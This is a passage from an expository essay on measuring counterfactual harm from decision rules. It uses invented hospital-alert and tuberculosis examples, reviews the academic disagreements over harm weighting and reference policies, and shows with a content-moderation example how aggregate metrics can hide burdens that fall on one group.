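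They first object that, in general, more people will die if policymakers give extra weight to harm. Richens and colleagues' example avoids this because both treatments have the same survival rate. Suppose instead that treatment 2 cures 81% of patients and kills 19%. One more patient in 100 now survives than with treatment 1. But treatment 2 still harms 9.5% of patients, so with λ = 1 it scores 71.5, which is lower than treatment 1's score. Someone who thinks killing is worse than letting die may accept the extra deaths that come from choosing treatment 1, but they should say so openly.

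Sarvet and Stensrud also object that nobody can check a patient's response type, so nobody can check whether a policy achieved its aim. In the invented hospital, with λ = 1, the system scores 20 minus the number of patients harmed. The trial with silent alerts shows only that this number is between 0 and 100, so the score could be from 20 to −80. To judge the system, the hospital would need a further rule, such as preparing for the worst case, and different reasonable rules can give different answers even with unlimited data.

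Their 2024 rejoinder adds a proof that whenever trial data and ordinary records together show that a treatment certainly harms somebody, they also show that it is worse on average for the people who would have chosen it or for those who would have avoided it. An evaluator can therefore detect harm without reasoning about individual response types. But the proof does not settle how much weight to give the harm detected.

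Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, reply to Richens and colleagues more directly, using an example with three options for dormant tuberculosis. Without treatment, a sixth of patients die and the rest stay as they are. Strong antibiotics cure half, with side effects, and leave half with extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis. Weak antibiotics cure a sixth and leave the rest with a less resistant form. At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on nothing, at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones, and at least two-thirds do better on nothing than on weak antibiotics. A doctor who always switched to whatever helped at least as many patients as it harmed could therefore move from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, and then back to no treatment.

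This is a good argument against just counting the people who do better or worse. It is weaker against Richens and colleagues, who measure how large each harm is. If they also keep the same default throughout, each treatment gets a single score, so the treatments can't be ranked in a circle. But the scores then depend heavily on the default. *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions* (2026) also stresses that harm only makes sense relative to a reference policy. For a hospital that already uses an alert, the default could be care with the alert or care without it, and switching the alert off could count as a harm.

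Shahn and Stensrud (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm a Doctor?*, offer a use for the limits that doesn't depend on settling this dispute. The upper limit on the share of patients harmed is also the most that a perfect doctor could gain over treating everyone, by withholding treatment from exactly the patients it would harm. In the invented hospital, perfect overrides would prevent 10 deteriorations, but the trial results alone are consistent with up to 100.

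They also estimate how often real doctors beat the rule. Suppose treating everyone improves outcomes by 25 points compared with treating nobody, while doctors' own choices improve them by 5. If no doctor does worse than treating nobody, then at most 20% of consultations are with doctors who do as well as the rule. A hospital could use this estimate to help decide how freely staff should override an alert.

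### Who benefits and who pays

*Quantifying Harm* (2022) points out that this dispute is entirely about harm to single individuals and leaves out harm to groups. A total can also hide which people bear the costs. Consider an invented platform with 10,000 members, 1,000 of whom write in a dialect that moderation software often misreads. The platform is choosing between two filters:

| | Abusive posts removed | Harmless posts removed, dialect writers | Harmless posts removed, other members | Harmless posts lost per 100 dialect writers | Harmless posts lost per 100 other members |
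|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 850 | 15 | 135 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Filter B | 850 | 120 | 30 | 12 | 0.3 |

Both filters remove 850 abusive posts and 150 harmless ones, so they have the same precision and the same net benefit at every threshold. But under filter B, dialect writers lose harmless posts at 36 times the rate of other members. Most members would probably prefer filter B, since it rarely removes their harmless posts. A vote or a satisfaction survey could therefore favour the less fair filter.

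Trading needless interventions against correct ones is easier to justify in a hospital than on a platform that filters posts. A patient doesn't know in advance whether an alert would save her or lead to needless treatment, so she might accept the gamble for herself. People who write in dialect already know that they are the ones who will lose posts under filter B. The platform is then trading one person's loss for another person's gain, at a rate neither of them chose.

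Benefits and burdens can fall on different people in hospitals too. *Association of an HIV-Prediction Model with Uptake of Preexposure Prophylaxis* reports that more patients received prescriptions for drugs that prevent HIV after a hospital added a prediction model to its alerts. The number of alerts that clinicians had to deal with rose almost eightfold.

Evaluators can deal with much of this by reporting benefits and burdens separately for each group before totaling them. They have to choose the groups carefully, because the average would hide the 120 lost posts if the platform sorted its members only by age or country. Small groups also give imprecise results, and a platform may not know who writes in which dialect. It could ask dialect speakers to review a sample of removals, which would also catch mistakes that other reviewers share with the software.
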